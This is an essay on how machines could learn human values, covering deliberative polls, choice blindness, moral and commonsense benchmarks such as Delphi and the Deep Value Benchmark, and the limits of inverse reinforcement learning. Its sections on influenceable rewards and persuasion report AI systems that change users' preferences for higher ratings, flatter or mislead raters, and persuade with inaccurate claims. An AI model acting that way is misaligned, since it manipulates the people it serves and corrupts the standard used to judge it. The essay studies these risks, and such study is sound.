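*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes to replace extrapolation with biology, defining human values through the moral intuitions that humans evolved as social animals. Scientists can study these intuitions and partly explain them. This approach would also give machines a theory of when people go wrong, because evolved intuitions are likely to mislead people in situations unlike any their ancestors met. The essay does not claim that evolved intuitions are correct, so it avoids having to derive an "ought" from an "is". When it says that people "should" do something, it usually means only that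 humans tend to judge that way.

The essay expects these intuitions to give only a partial ordering of outcomes, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. They clearly count against an AI killing everyone and in favor of fairness, but people debate many other questions, and on some subjects the intuitions give almost no guidance. A great many different objectives would therefore be compatible with them.

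Such a target would barely change in a lifetime, which is an advantage over one that depends on what people happen to read. But Americans' genes hardly changed between 1958 and 2021, yet their approval of interracial marriage rose from 4 percent to 94 percent. Evolved intuitions may not settle whether interracial marriage is acceptable, in which case a machine would need another source for the answer. Or the majority in 1958 may have been misapplying those intuitions, in which case the theory would have to explain how to recognize such mistakes.

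### What happens when people deliberate

Researchers have observed people reflecting over a weekend in deliberative polls, though nobody can observe ideal reflection. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method. Organizers survey a random sample of the public and bring many of those people together. Participants receive balanced briefing papers, talk in small moderated groups and question experts, then take the survey again.

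About 300 people took part in the first British deliberative poll, on crime, in 1994. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57 to 38 percent. In 2019, more than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Texas discussing five national issues, while a control group answered the same questions without deliberating. Among Republicans, support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live and work in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democrats became less supportive of some expensive social programs.

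These changes are large enough to cast doubt on treating a person's first answer as their settled view. But they don't measure how much people's values changed, because some answers depend on facts. Whether prison reduces crime is a factual question, and a voter may turn against an immigration rule after learning what it would do, while still caring about the same things.

Deliberation can also widen disagreement between communities. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. Some groups came from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and the others from conservative Colorado Springs. After the discussions, the people from Boulder were more liberal, those from Colorado Springs were more conservative, and members of each group agreed more closely with one another.

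This looks like a small version of Carlsmith's worry, since the outcome depended on whom people reflected with. Someone who hopes for convergence could answer that these groups lacked the mixed membership and balanced briefings of a deliberative poll, and that better procedures would bring people's views closer together. That may well be right, but calling a mixed group the better procedure is itself a judgement about how people ought to reflect. Christian List and colleagues (2013) found a more limited kind of convergence in deliberative polls. Afterwards, people's rankings of the options fitted more closely along a single scale, such as left to right. Participants agreed more about what the dispute was about, though they could still disagree about what to do.

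### Defending a view you didn't give

Reflection on values starts from judgements that people recognize as their own, but Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) showed that people can be surprisingly bad at recognizing them. They asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with moral statements on a clipboard survey. Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

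The survey used a magician's trick to reverse two of the statements. When participants turned the page, a slip carrying the original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed versions with the opposite meaning. A person who had opposed the monitoring would now see a rating in favor of it. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers. About 69 percent accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. The researchers call this choice blindness.

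A few participants may have gone along with the mistake to avoid an awkward conversation. But politeness can't easily explain the results of a later experiment on political attitudes by Strandberg and colleagues (2018). People's own ratings shifted towards the false answer, and the shift was still there a week later. The shift was larger when they had argued for the false answer.

Choice blindness also occurs outside moral questions. The same researchers first found it in 2005, when they asked people which of two faces was more attractive and then handed them the photograph they had rejected. Presumably few people would defend a survey answer saying that lit stoves are cold, but the trick might work well with an unfamiliar question of fact, such as how many burns happen in kitchens each year. Someone could then correct the answer by looking up the number of burns. The researchers could try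 to correct a reversed answer about monitoring by showing the person the original rating, but by then the person may sincerely prefer the new one.

### A learner that can change its target

If people's values can change this easily, a machine that learns them may also change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that standard training methods treat what a person wants as fixed, and they give a mathematical account of what happens when it changes. If θ is a person's state of mind, including beliefs, emotions and preferences, then R(a; θ) is how someone in that state rates an action a. The rating can change when θ does, so developers have to decide which rating counts.

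One of their examples has a recommendation system that can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob starts out hating the idea and rates it −100. But seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates more of it +100. Suppose the system counts each action by how Bob rates it at the time:

total = R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + … + R(aₙ; θₙ).

If the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step, the total is −100 + 100(n − 1), which is positive from the third step on, so the system does best by converting him. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommendation systems that train for clicks over a long period implicitly use this objective.

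Using only Bob's original ratings protects him if he starts out hostile to conspiracy theories, but if he already believes them, the system will try to keep him that way and pull him back if he recovers. Using only his final ratings is worse, because if the system converts him, his new ratings justify everything it did to convert him. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles using final ratings, since raters judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them.

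They compare eight objectives and find none satisfactory. One of the safest lets the system act only if the person would be at least as well off as without it, judged from every state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing. Coherent extrapolated volition is a type of objective that trusts one state of mind above the others. Somebody must then decide which state to trust, and pursuing what the person wants in that state can still change them for the worse. For example, a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet may hate the life once a machine has talked him into it.

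We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the influence is good. If the example involved exercises instead of conspiracy theories, and the old woman detested them until her legs got stronger but then wouldn't miss them for anything, many people would want the robot to encourage her. But the ratings could look exactly the same if the robot persuaded her that she had never really enjoyed cooking, so that she stopped asking to do it.

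Machines can also change the facts they have learned about. If the robot expects to find butter in the cupboard, it can harmlessly make that belief true by buying some. Changing the old woman's preferences is riskier, because it also changes the standard for judging the robot. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

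### How far a conversation can move people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured how much influence current AI systems have. They analyzed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

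Members of the public moved people by 4.7 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, moved them by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

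The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

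Policy attitudes and small donations aren't the same as moral values, and many of the arguments were about facts, so one finding is also relevant to commonsense knowledge. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. During a conversation, then, a factual belief may be as easy to change as a value, but the person may later discover a factual error by checking the claim or acting on it.

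Most of the effect on policy attitudes wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new choice about four and a half months later.

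This gives some support to scepticism about path dependence, since it suggests that people tend to drift back towards where they started. Changes in factual beliefs can last longer. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had an AI argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered two months later. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the topics differed and the second study followed up much sooner. Both studies also tested only brief encounters with a stranger. A home-care robot would talk to the old woman every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

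## What benchmarks show that language models have learned of each

Most people can say without much thought what a magnet will pick up, or whether it is wrong to read a friend's diary. Researchers ask language models both kinds of question and compare the answers with people's. The moral questions test only what models have learned about stated values.

### Nearly perfect scores on commonsense

OpenBookQA, a typical commonsense test, consists of multiple-choice questions that paid workers wrote from simple facts. One worker started from the fact that poison harms living things and asked which it would harm: a tree, a robot, a house or a car. People match the answer key on 91.7 percent of the 500 questions reserved for testing. According to scores that Nguyen and colleagues took from a January 2025 public collection, an April 2024 version of GPT-4 matched it on 97 percent and Anthropic's Claude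 3 Opus on 95.6 percent. GPT-4 missed only 15 questions, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement in later models.

A score above the human one means that GPT-4 agreed with the question writers more often than other people did. On questions about poison and trees, it probably just knew more. But the audits of commonsense tests found that some official answers are doubtful. If a quarter of a test's official answers were wrong, a model with flawless commonsense would score 75 percent. A model could score 97 percent only by repeating at least 22 of every 25 mistakes, perhaps because it had learned the question writers' habits or had seen the questions in its training text.

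### Thirty-five models take a survey

Nguyen and colleagues tested 35 language models without an answer key, asking each model Whiting and Watts's two questions about all 4,407 statements. A model's overall score combines how often it sides with the human majority and how often it correctly predicts the majority's side. Like a statement's score, it is the square root of the two shares multiplied together. For GPT-5, these shares were 71.9 and 79.6 percent, which gives a score of 75.7 percent. The researchers then compared every model with each of the 2,046 people on the 50 statements that person had rated. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third of people. The best model, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5 percent.

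These models are old; all but GPT-5, which is from August 2025, came out between October 2022 and June 2024. But age can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 ranked only sixteenth, well behind Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. Ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one, imply that users would prefer GPT-5 to Mistral-7B about 85 percent of the time. The survey also doesn't measure the same thing as accuracy on everyday facts. OLMo-7B, another small model, scored 73 percent on the survey despite doing slightly worse than random guessing on OpenBookQA, while Claude 3 Sonnet got 91.8 percent on OpenBookQA and only about 61 percent on the survey.

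The benchmark partly measures how readily a model accepts a loose generalization. The researchers let GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, explain some of its answers. It sometimes rejected the statement that people open a window when they feel hot, on the grounds that some turn on the air conditioning, although it had obviously learned why people open windows. It also rejected a statement that truth need not be tangible, but then gave an explanation that tended to agree with it.

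The instructions also affected the scores. When the researchers told the models to answer as independent survey participants and ignore what the researchers might want to hear, GPT-4o's score rose from 75.2 to 81.3 percent and GPT-3.5's fell from 76.8 to 63.7 percent, even though the models themselves had not changed. So the finding that most models score below the median person is good evidence that they answer differently from Americans on a survey website, but much weaker evidence that they lack common sense.

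Nguyen and colleagues also used each model to simulate a population. If a model's probability of answering yes is 0.7, they treat this as 70 percent of the population answering yes. They then score each statement as they would for real people. For example, in GPT-3.5's simulated population, 95 percent agreed with "Experience is imperative to run a country", but only 40 percent expected others to agree, so the statement scored 60 percent, compared with 83 percent among real people.

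Across all the statements, the best simulated crowds correlated with the human one at 0.43, well below the 0.60 between two halves of the human sample. The fairer comparison is with 0.75, the human figure corrected for the smaller size of the halves, because the researchers compared the models with the full sample. GPT-4o reached 0.13, lower than the older GPT-3.5 at 0.33. A model can predict the majority view quite well but still poorly estimate how many people hold it.

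### Descriptions and norms from the same raters

The survey's statements include both descriptions and norms, so it also allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of learning. Here are five models' overall scores on each kind.

| Model | Descriptive statements | Normative statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 85.0% | 81.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 (April 2024) | 82.6% | 79.8% |
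| GPT-5 | 78.5% | 74.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.2% | 74.3% |

Of the 35 models, 32 did better on descriptions than on norms, but usually by only a few points. Some of that gap arises because people divide more evenly over norms. When 12 of 21 raters agree with a statement, another 21 might easily have produced the opposite majority, so no model could reliably match the result, whatever it had learned.

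This fairly strongly supports the inference from commonsense to values, but only for stated values, and few of the survey's norms are ones people would quarrel over.

### Delphi and its textbook

Models trained specifically on moral judgements do better still. On the commonsense morality section of ETHICS, which excludes disputed stories, the best model of 2020 was right about 90 percent of the time after training on similar stories. It was right only about 63 percent of the time on a second set of stories, chosen because models often got them wrong.

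Choi's group went much further with Delphi. The original preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), explains that all 1.7 million judgements in Delphi's training set came from existing collections, and that the group left the crowdworkers' verdicts unchanged. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that about 1.5 million came from a single collection on everyday social norms and 21,000 came from ETHICS. Most of the crowdworkers were educated white Americans.

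The group built Delphi on top of Unicorn, a model it had already trained on commonsense questions, because moral judgement often depends on knowing how the world works. To see that you shouldn't ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, you have to know what the socket would do to the child. Delphi's answers also mix the two kinds of knowledge. It classified throwing a ball as okay, throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude.

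Delphi matched the workers on 92.8 percent of judgements it had not seen. GPT-4 matched them on 79.5 percent without extra training, and Jiang and colleagues take the difference to show that developers need to teach machines morality explicitly. Two of their other results make this less clear. Delphi reached 86.9 percent after training on only a thousandth of the examples, fewer than two thousand judgements, and GPT-3 went from 60.2 to 82.8 percent when the researchers put some examples in its prompt. These are too few examples to teach a model right from wrong, so it seems more likely that the underlying models had already absorbed most of what they needed from ordinary text, and that the examples mainly showed them what sort of answer these workers give.

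Delphi could also adjust its answers to some changes of context. It labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that it also classified ignoring a call from your boss as bad on a workday but justifiable if you are in a meeting. But Delphi's developers admitted that it had trouble with unlawful acts, noting that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

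When the group put Delphi on a public website in October 2021, visitors soon found wordings that produced much worse answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that some answers were racist, sexist or in favor of genocide. Within days the site had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to tick three boxes before they could ask anything. Other answers were merely strange, such as those reported in Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us*, where Delphi's answer was "bad" for becoming a robot but "acceptable" for becoming a cyborg.

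Carnegie Council also asked Delphi about spending different sums on your children's Christmas presents. Delphi rated $15 as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. The order is sensible, but the line for wastefulness is too high. That may be a failure of commonsense as much as of morality, since it could come from misjudging how much money $15 million is. Few crowdworkers had probably rated presents that expensive, so Delphi had to extrapolate.

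### Does a prediction tell people what to do?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to the whole project. Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it describes people's moral judgements. The critics replied that a moral judgement is by nature a claim about what someone ought to do, so a machine that judges new cases is prescribing conduct. They accepted that Delphi might reproduce the opinions of the people it learned from, but denied that an average of opinions can replace a system of ethics. In their view, people form ethics by arguing and dissenting from accepted opinions, and an average taken at one moment leaves out that process.

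They also found a tension in the developers' wish for diverse judgements. Someone who describes a society's morals should record conflicting views, but a machine that has to give one verdict can't use them in the same way without contradicting itself.

This objection is partly about presentation. Delphi's output was "it's wrong", when it could have been "most of our raters would call this wrong". The second wording would have been a prediction, like a pollster's forecast that 60 percent of voters will support a law, which doesn't tell anyone to support it. Choi's group denied that Delphi had any moral authority, and Jiang and colleagues say that releasing the judgements doesn't mean endorsing them. They also defend learning from examples as a way to keep the researchers' own values out of the result as far as possible. But the critics are right that a visitor to the website would have seen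 a verdict, and that nobody could hold Delphi responsible for it.

Some of their complaints are about the data, and these affect how to interpret the 92.8 percent. Delphi's output included the statements that it's bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, and that you shouldn't drink coffee if you are Mormon. The first is medical advice and the second is a rule of one religion, but both counted as moral judgements. Even "should I do my homework?" can be a question about what you want, what would serve your goals, or what the rules require, and only the last might be a moral question. Delphi's developers reply that they included both moral norms and other social norms because psychologists have found no clear boundary between them. That choice is reasonable, but it means a high score covers a good deal of etiquette and health advice.

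For Delphi's free-form answers, Talat and colleagues report, the developers had three workers assess each one and went with the majority. Suppose 60 percent of all workers would accept an answer. The chance that at least two out of three accept it is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65,

so about a third of such panels would return the minority's verdict. Where people largely agree, three workers are plenty. On contested questions, a mark of right or wrong from a panel that size says little about what most people think, let alone about who is right.

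### When the wording or the country changes

The phrasing of a question can still change the moral advice of later models, though less easily than it changed Delphi's. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave several chatbots moral dilemmas and varied whether the question was about doing something or refraining from it. Most of the chatbots tended to answer no to both versions, which meant giving opposite advice. GPT-4o's survey answers on commonsense also changed with the instructions, so sensitivity to wording doesn't distinguish values from facts, but it does make a model's moral view hard to identify.

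Johnson et al. (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, examined cultural skew in a 2021 version of GPT-3, from before developers routinely trained models on human feedback. They asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. It presented Australia's gun policy as a threat to liberty and summarised a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel as being about immigration control. It turned a feminist text by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice that assumed men and women have fixed natures. It summarised United Nations documents more faithfully, which the researchers suggest may be because the documents were worded to suit many countries.

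These results show that a model can absorb one culture's values from text so thoroughly that it misreports another's, though they don't describe current chatbots. The mistakes were easy to detect because anyone could compare the summary with the original. If a robot took an American view of how much independence an old woman in Osaka should have, there would be no original to check it against, though her neighbours might notice the mistake.

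### The right answer for the wrong reason

A high score also doesn't show why a model gave its answers. If the kinder option on a moral test were also the more politely worded one in 95 questions out of 100, a model that noticed only polite wording would score 95 percent, slightly more than Delphi did on its own test. You would need to look at the other five questions to find out what it had learned.

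Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built a test entirely out of such questions. They first show a model some choices by an imaginary user, in which a value and a surface feature always go together. For instance, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The researchers then swap the pairs, and the model has to predict whether the same user will choose the harm-avoiding assistant that writes informally or the just one that writes formally. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value:

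rate = (predictions that follow the value) / (all predictions).

A model that always followed the value would score 1, one that always followed the surface feature would score 0, and one that guessed would score about 0.5.

The researchers drew the values from two established lists, taking six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping faith and making up for past wrongs, and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security and tradition. GPT-4o proposed the surface features, and the researchers kept 20 pairs that human raters considered shallow, fairly neutral and widely applicable. They set the choices in realistic work in eight fields, including healthcare, law and finance.

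Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta produced almost 105,000 usable predictions. On average the models followed the value 30 percent of the time, and each did so less often than chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. The rate was highest for tradition, at 51 percent, followed by concern for everyone's welfare, which Schwartz calls universalism, at 42 percent.

It would be easy to read too much into the 30 percent, because the examples don't reveal what the user cares about. Let V be the hypothesis that the user is choosing by the value, S the hypothesis that the user is choosing by the style, and D the choices the model has seen. Both hypotheses predict every one of those choices perfectly, so by the rules of probability

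P(V | D) / P(S | D) = P(V) / P(S).

The evidence doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. This fits the finding that the rate was 0.31 after 4 examples and 0.30 after 20 or 40. The test therefore measures which explanation a model favours before it has any evidence to separate them. Someone who has picked the formal assistant forty times may well like formality, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. They suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw rate.

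The follow-up experiments are harder to explain away. Explicitly telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the rate only to 0.33. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.25, apparently because the reasoning often dwelt on the surface features. But when the researchers named the values involved, as they had for human participants in a check on the materials, the models matched options to values accurately. The models had trouble working out which value lay behind someone's choices when they weren't given its name.

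It is less clear how well people would do at the models' task. In that check, participants predicted the choice correctly 91 percent of the time, but they already knew the user's values and did not have to infer them from examples. The models were ordinary chat models from 2024 and early 2025, and they learned from examples in a prompt, not from further training. The benchmark therefore can't establish that models in general learn shallow preferences instead of values, but it does show that a model can have learned what "non-maleficence" means and still base its prediction on formal tone.

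### Where the two kinds of learning part

Language models also follow surface features in tasks that don't involve values. Ashkinaze and colleagues connect their result with research on analogies, where language models rely too much on associations, much as small children do. A four-year-old who is told that a horse belongs to a stable and asked what a chicken belongs to may say "egg". Similarly, if every hot pan in a robot's training examples happened to be black, the robot might learn that black pans burn people.

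The difference is in how someone would find the mistake. The robot's developers can put a cold black pan and a hot silver one on the table and measure their temperatures. Suppose the old woman has always chosen the carer who let her make her own decisions, and that this carer also happened to call her Mrs instead of using her first name. The developers can offer her a bossy carer who calls her Mrs and an easygoing one who doesn't. That would be a good experiment, and it might well settle what the robot should predict, but neither it nor any number of further choices would settle whether her choice was a considered one or whether her daughter should have overruled it.

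These tests are also little help in predicting what a model will do, since even people's answers to moral questions are an imperfect guide to their behavior. Talat and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently depending on whether they read them as text or acted them out in virtual reality. Almost all of the tests described here used text, and most required only a single word or letter as an answer. For commonsense knowledge, such as the robot's knowledge of stoves, being able to give the right answer is most of what anyone wants. But a robot that picks the humane option on a test may still cook the old woman's dinner itself because that is quicker.

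## What human behaviour and ratings can reveal about values

Any benchmark has a limited number of questions, so a poor score may only show that a model needed more data. Suppose the home-care robot had unlimited data and could predict exactly what the old woman would do and say in any situation. You might expect it to have learned what she values.

What people do depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it. A woman might stir salt into her tea because she keeps the salt and sugar in similar jars. A robot could predict this perfectly and still need a reason to call it a mistake rather than a taste for salty tea. It doesn't have to tell her wants from her mistakes if its only job is to predict her, but it does if it is to help her do better than she would alone.

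Researchers call the attempt to work out people's wants from their behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle what someone wants, however much of it a machine observes. They divide a person into two parts. The reward R gives a number to every action in every situation and represents what the person wants. The planner p turns that reward into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's good sense and all of their biases. If π is what the person would do in every possible situation, then p and R explain it when

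p(R) = π.

For any behaviour π and any reward, there is a planner that produces π from that reward, because one possible planner produces π no matter what the reward is.

### Three explanations of the same habits

Suppose the old woman always chooses tea over coffee in the morning and always cooks dinner herself when the robot offers to do it. At least three explanations would fit this behaviour.

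| Explanation | Reward for tea / coffee | Reward for cooking / letting the robot cook | How she chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | She takes the option with the higher reward. |
| Anti-rational | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | She takes the option with the lower reward. |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | She has fixed habits: tea in the morning, cooking in the evening. |

All three explanations predict the same behaviour for the rest of her life, but a robot that tried to maximize her reward would act differently under each. Under the rational explanation, it would make her tea and hand her a pan. Under the anti-rational one, it would bring her coffee and keep her away from the stove. If the explanation was that she is indifferent, it would have no reason to do anything for her.

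If the rational explanation is true and the robot acts on the anti-rational one, she gets 0 for the day when she could have had 2. Researchers use "regret" to mean the shortfall from the best available course of action, and in this example it is as large as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a related proof that a machine with no information about which reward is right can't avoid high regret by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, its regret will be at least half of the worst possible under some reward.

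Nobody believes the anti-rational explanation, but it is hard to say what evidence counts against it. Her saying that she likes tea doesn't, because speech is also behaviour, and an anti-rational speaker would say she liked whatever she hated. Watching her in new situations doesn't help either, though a rational agent's choices in a wide enough range of situations can reveal which of several rewards it is pursuing.

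### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The indifferent explanation can be made from the shortest program that generates the old woman's behaviour by calling everything it produces a habit and adding a reward of zero. The result is only a few symbols longer than that program, and no other explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation has to generate her behaviour.

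The anti-rational explanation is cheap too. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so you can reverse everything she wants by adding two minus signs.

The explanation her family would accept seems to need more information, such as that the salt was a mistake and the tea wasn't. It also has to specify how strongly each bias affects her. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and biases would need a great many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones.

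One critic objected that the same argument would defeat Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain events by combining the universe's initial conditions with general laws, but they could instead start with an empty universe and add one enormous law that lists everything that ever happens. This doesn't worry physicists, because a few short laws are probably the briefest way to generate that list. Similarly, if the old woman's brain contains wants and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour may contain them too. The indifferent explanation would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because it would need that program plus a few symbols.

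This is a good objection to relying on the most absurd explanations. A defender of the theorem replied that a little extra information would rule those out, but many less absurd ones would remain. Another participant doubted that people's behaviour is driven by anything like a reward in their heads. If it isn't, the shortest program for the old woman's behaviour won't divide neatly into wants and mistakes, and somebody will have to decide which parts of her behaviour the robot should serve and which it should correct.

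### When the evidence never separates two explanations

Evidence about facts also often fits more than one explanation. The robot may not know whether a pan's handle got hot because it is made of iron or because it was over the flame. But it can turn the handle away from the flame and check whether it still gets hot. Rival hypotheses about the physical world usually predict different results for some observation, even if nobody has made that observation yet.

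*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post, describes an imaginary exception. It supposes that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, requires. No observation could count for or against the angels. However, an engineer who believed in them would calculate the same orbits as everyone else, so the mistake would be harmless unless the engineer also worried about the angels' welfare. It can be just as impossible to tell explanations of behaviour apart by observation, but acting on the wrong one can do enormous harm.

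A discussion under the post gives a more realistic example. Someone drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. A machine could conclude that she would rather not drink coffee and drinks it only because she can't wake up without it. It could also conclude that she wants heroin, since she would keep taking it if she tried it, and that she is making a mistake by not trying it. With a suitable account of her biases, either conclusion fits everything she does. Most people would find the first plausible and the second appalling, but they would be relying on their views about addiction and what makes a life go well.

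A machine that reached the right answer about a person's values might not have discovered it. *Learning values, or defining them?* contrasts the radius of the Earth, which is the same whoever measures it, with the question of who won a football match when everyone knows all the relevant facts. Even an all-knowing being might have no definite answer to the second. If a method for learning values can reach an answer only by adding assumptions, it may partly be deciding what the person's values are.

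Looking inside someone's head might help reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a very strong hand at poker and matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better than hers. These opposite wants lead to the same action. If you could see whether her brain estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, you could tell which one she has. But you would first need to know what each part of her brain represents.

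Even a complete description of how an agent works can leave open what it wants. *Humans have no values* describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses a different button. You could say that the switch makes the agent malfunction or that it changes what the agent wants, because the program, though fully known, fits both descriptions.

### What people assume about one another

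People nevertheless agree about what someone wants in most ordinary cases. Because their theorem applies to people as well as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that they didn't get from observation. These "normative assumptions" include beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour.

Standard methods for learning preferences already build in such an assumption. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, most of them treat people as noisily rational, so that the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to

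exp(β × U(c)),

where U is how much the person values it and β is how reliably they choose well. If β is 0, people choose at random, and as β grows they almost always take the best option. Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves their product unchanged, so the old woman who loves tea and the anti-rational one who hates it would make exactly the same choices. Researchers exclude the anti-rational one by requiring that β not be negative, and no data could have told them to do that.

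That requirement is easy to accept, but noisy rationality also treats mistakes as random. If the two jars stay where they are, the old woman may salt her tea every week, and the robot will conclude that she likes it salty. Developers could give the robot a list of known biases, but they might leave some out. They could instead have it learn her biases and wants together, but Armstrong argues that this can't work without further assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. On that view, she grabs a jar without reading the label because reading every label would take all day. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach could work in theory but would be extremely difficult in practice.

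Bayesian models of other minds put assumptions like these to work. They start with prior probabilities for what a person wants and believes, and update them when the person acts. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Suppose he picks the can he wants 95 percent of the time, and the machine has good reason to think he hates anchovies, so it gives only a 1 percent prior probability to his wanting them. Then the probability that he made a mistake is

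(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 84 percent.

If the machine had started by assigning the two wants equal probability, the figure would be 5 percent. The method gives sensible answers when the priors are sensible, but it provides no way to find such priors.

One source of information about values is what people write, including remarks like "she salted her tea by mistake". Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers whether a machine could use such remarks. It might learn only to predict them, without treating them as true, just as you can predict a dishonest politician's promise without believing it. In his optimistic scenario, developers label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the machine then understands enough to learn the rest from novels and psychology papers. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are so tangled together in the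 brain that a few examples don't separate them, and the machine goes wrong as soon as it meets a kind of case that nobody labelled.

Later language models provide fairly good evidence for the optimistic scenario in ordinary cases. Delphi did nearly as well when its developers trained it on only a thousandth of its 1.7 million labelled judgements, and a current chatbot could easily guess what happened to the tea. People wrote the training text with their shared assumptions in mind, so a model that predicts it well probably absorbs many of them. The evidence is weaker where people's assumptions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research from 1984 that found Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently. The old woman's doctor may think she insists on cooking out of stubbornness, while her neighbour thinks she loves it. A model that has read what people like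 each of them write still has to choose between the two explanations.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If a woman skips her exercises but is always glad when she has done them, the difference may reveal a bias. This evidence is useful, but someone has to assume that her approval is a better guide to her values than her behaviour. That assumption might be wrong if, for example, she approves of letting a robot cook only because her daughter has made her feel guilty.

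### Predicting values that nobody has expressed

Even a robot that correctly interpreted all of someone's past behaviour would meet situations in which that person had never shown a preference. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never met the man. He infers this from what scorpions do and from the cousin's presumed wish to stay healthy. In his view, people's values look like a hopelessly long list only because researchers ignore the reasons that connect them.

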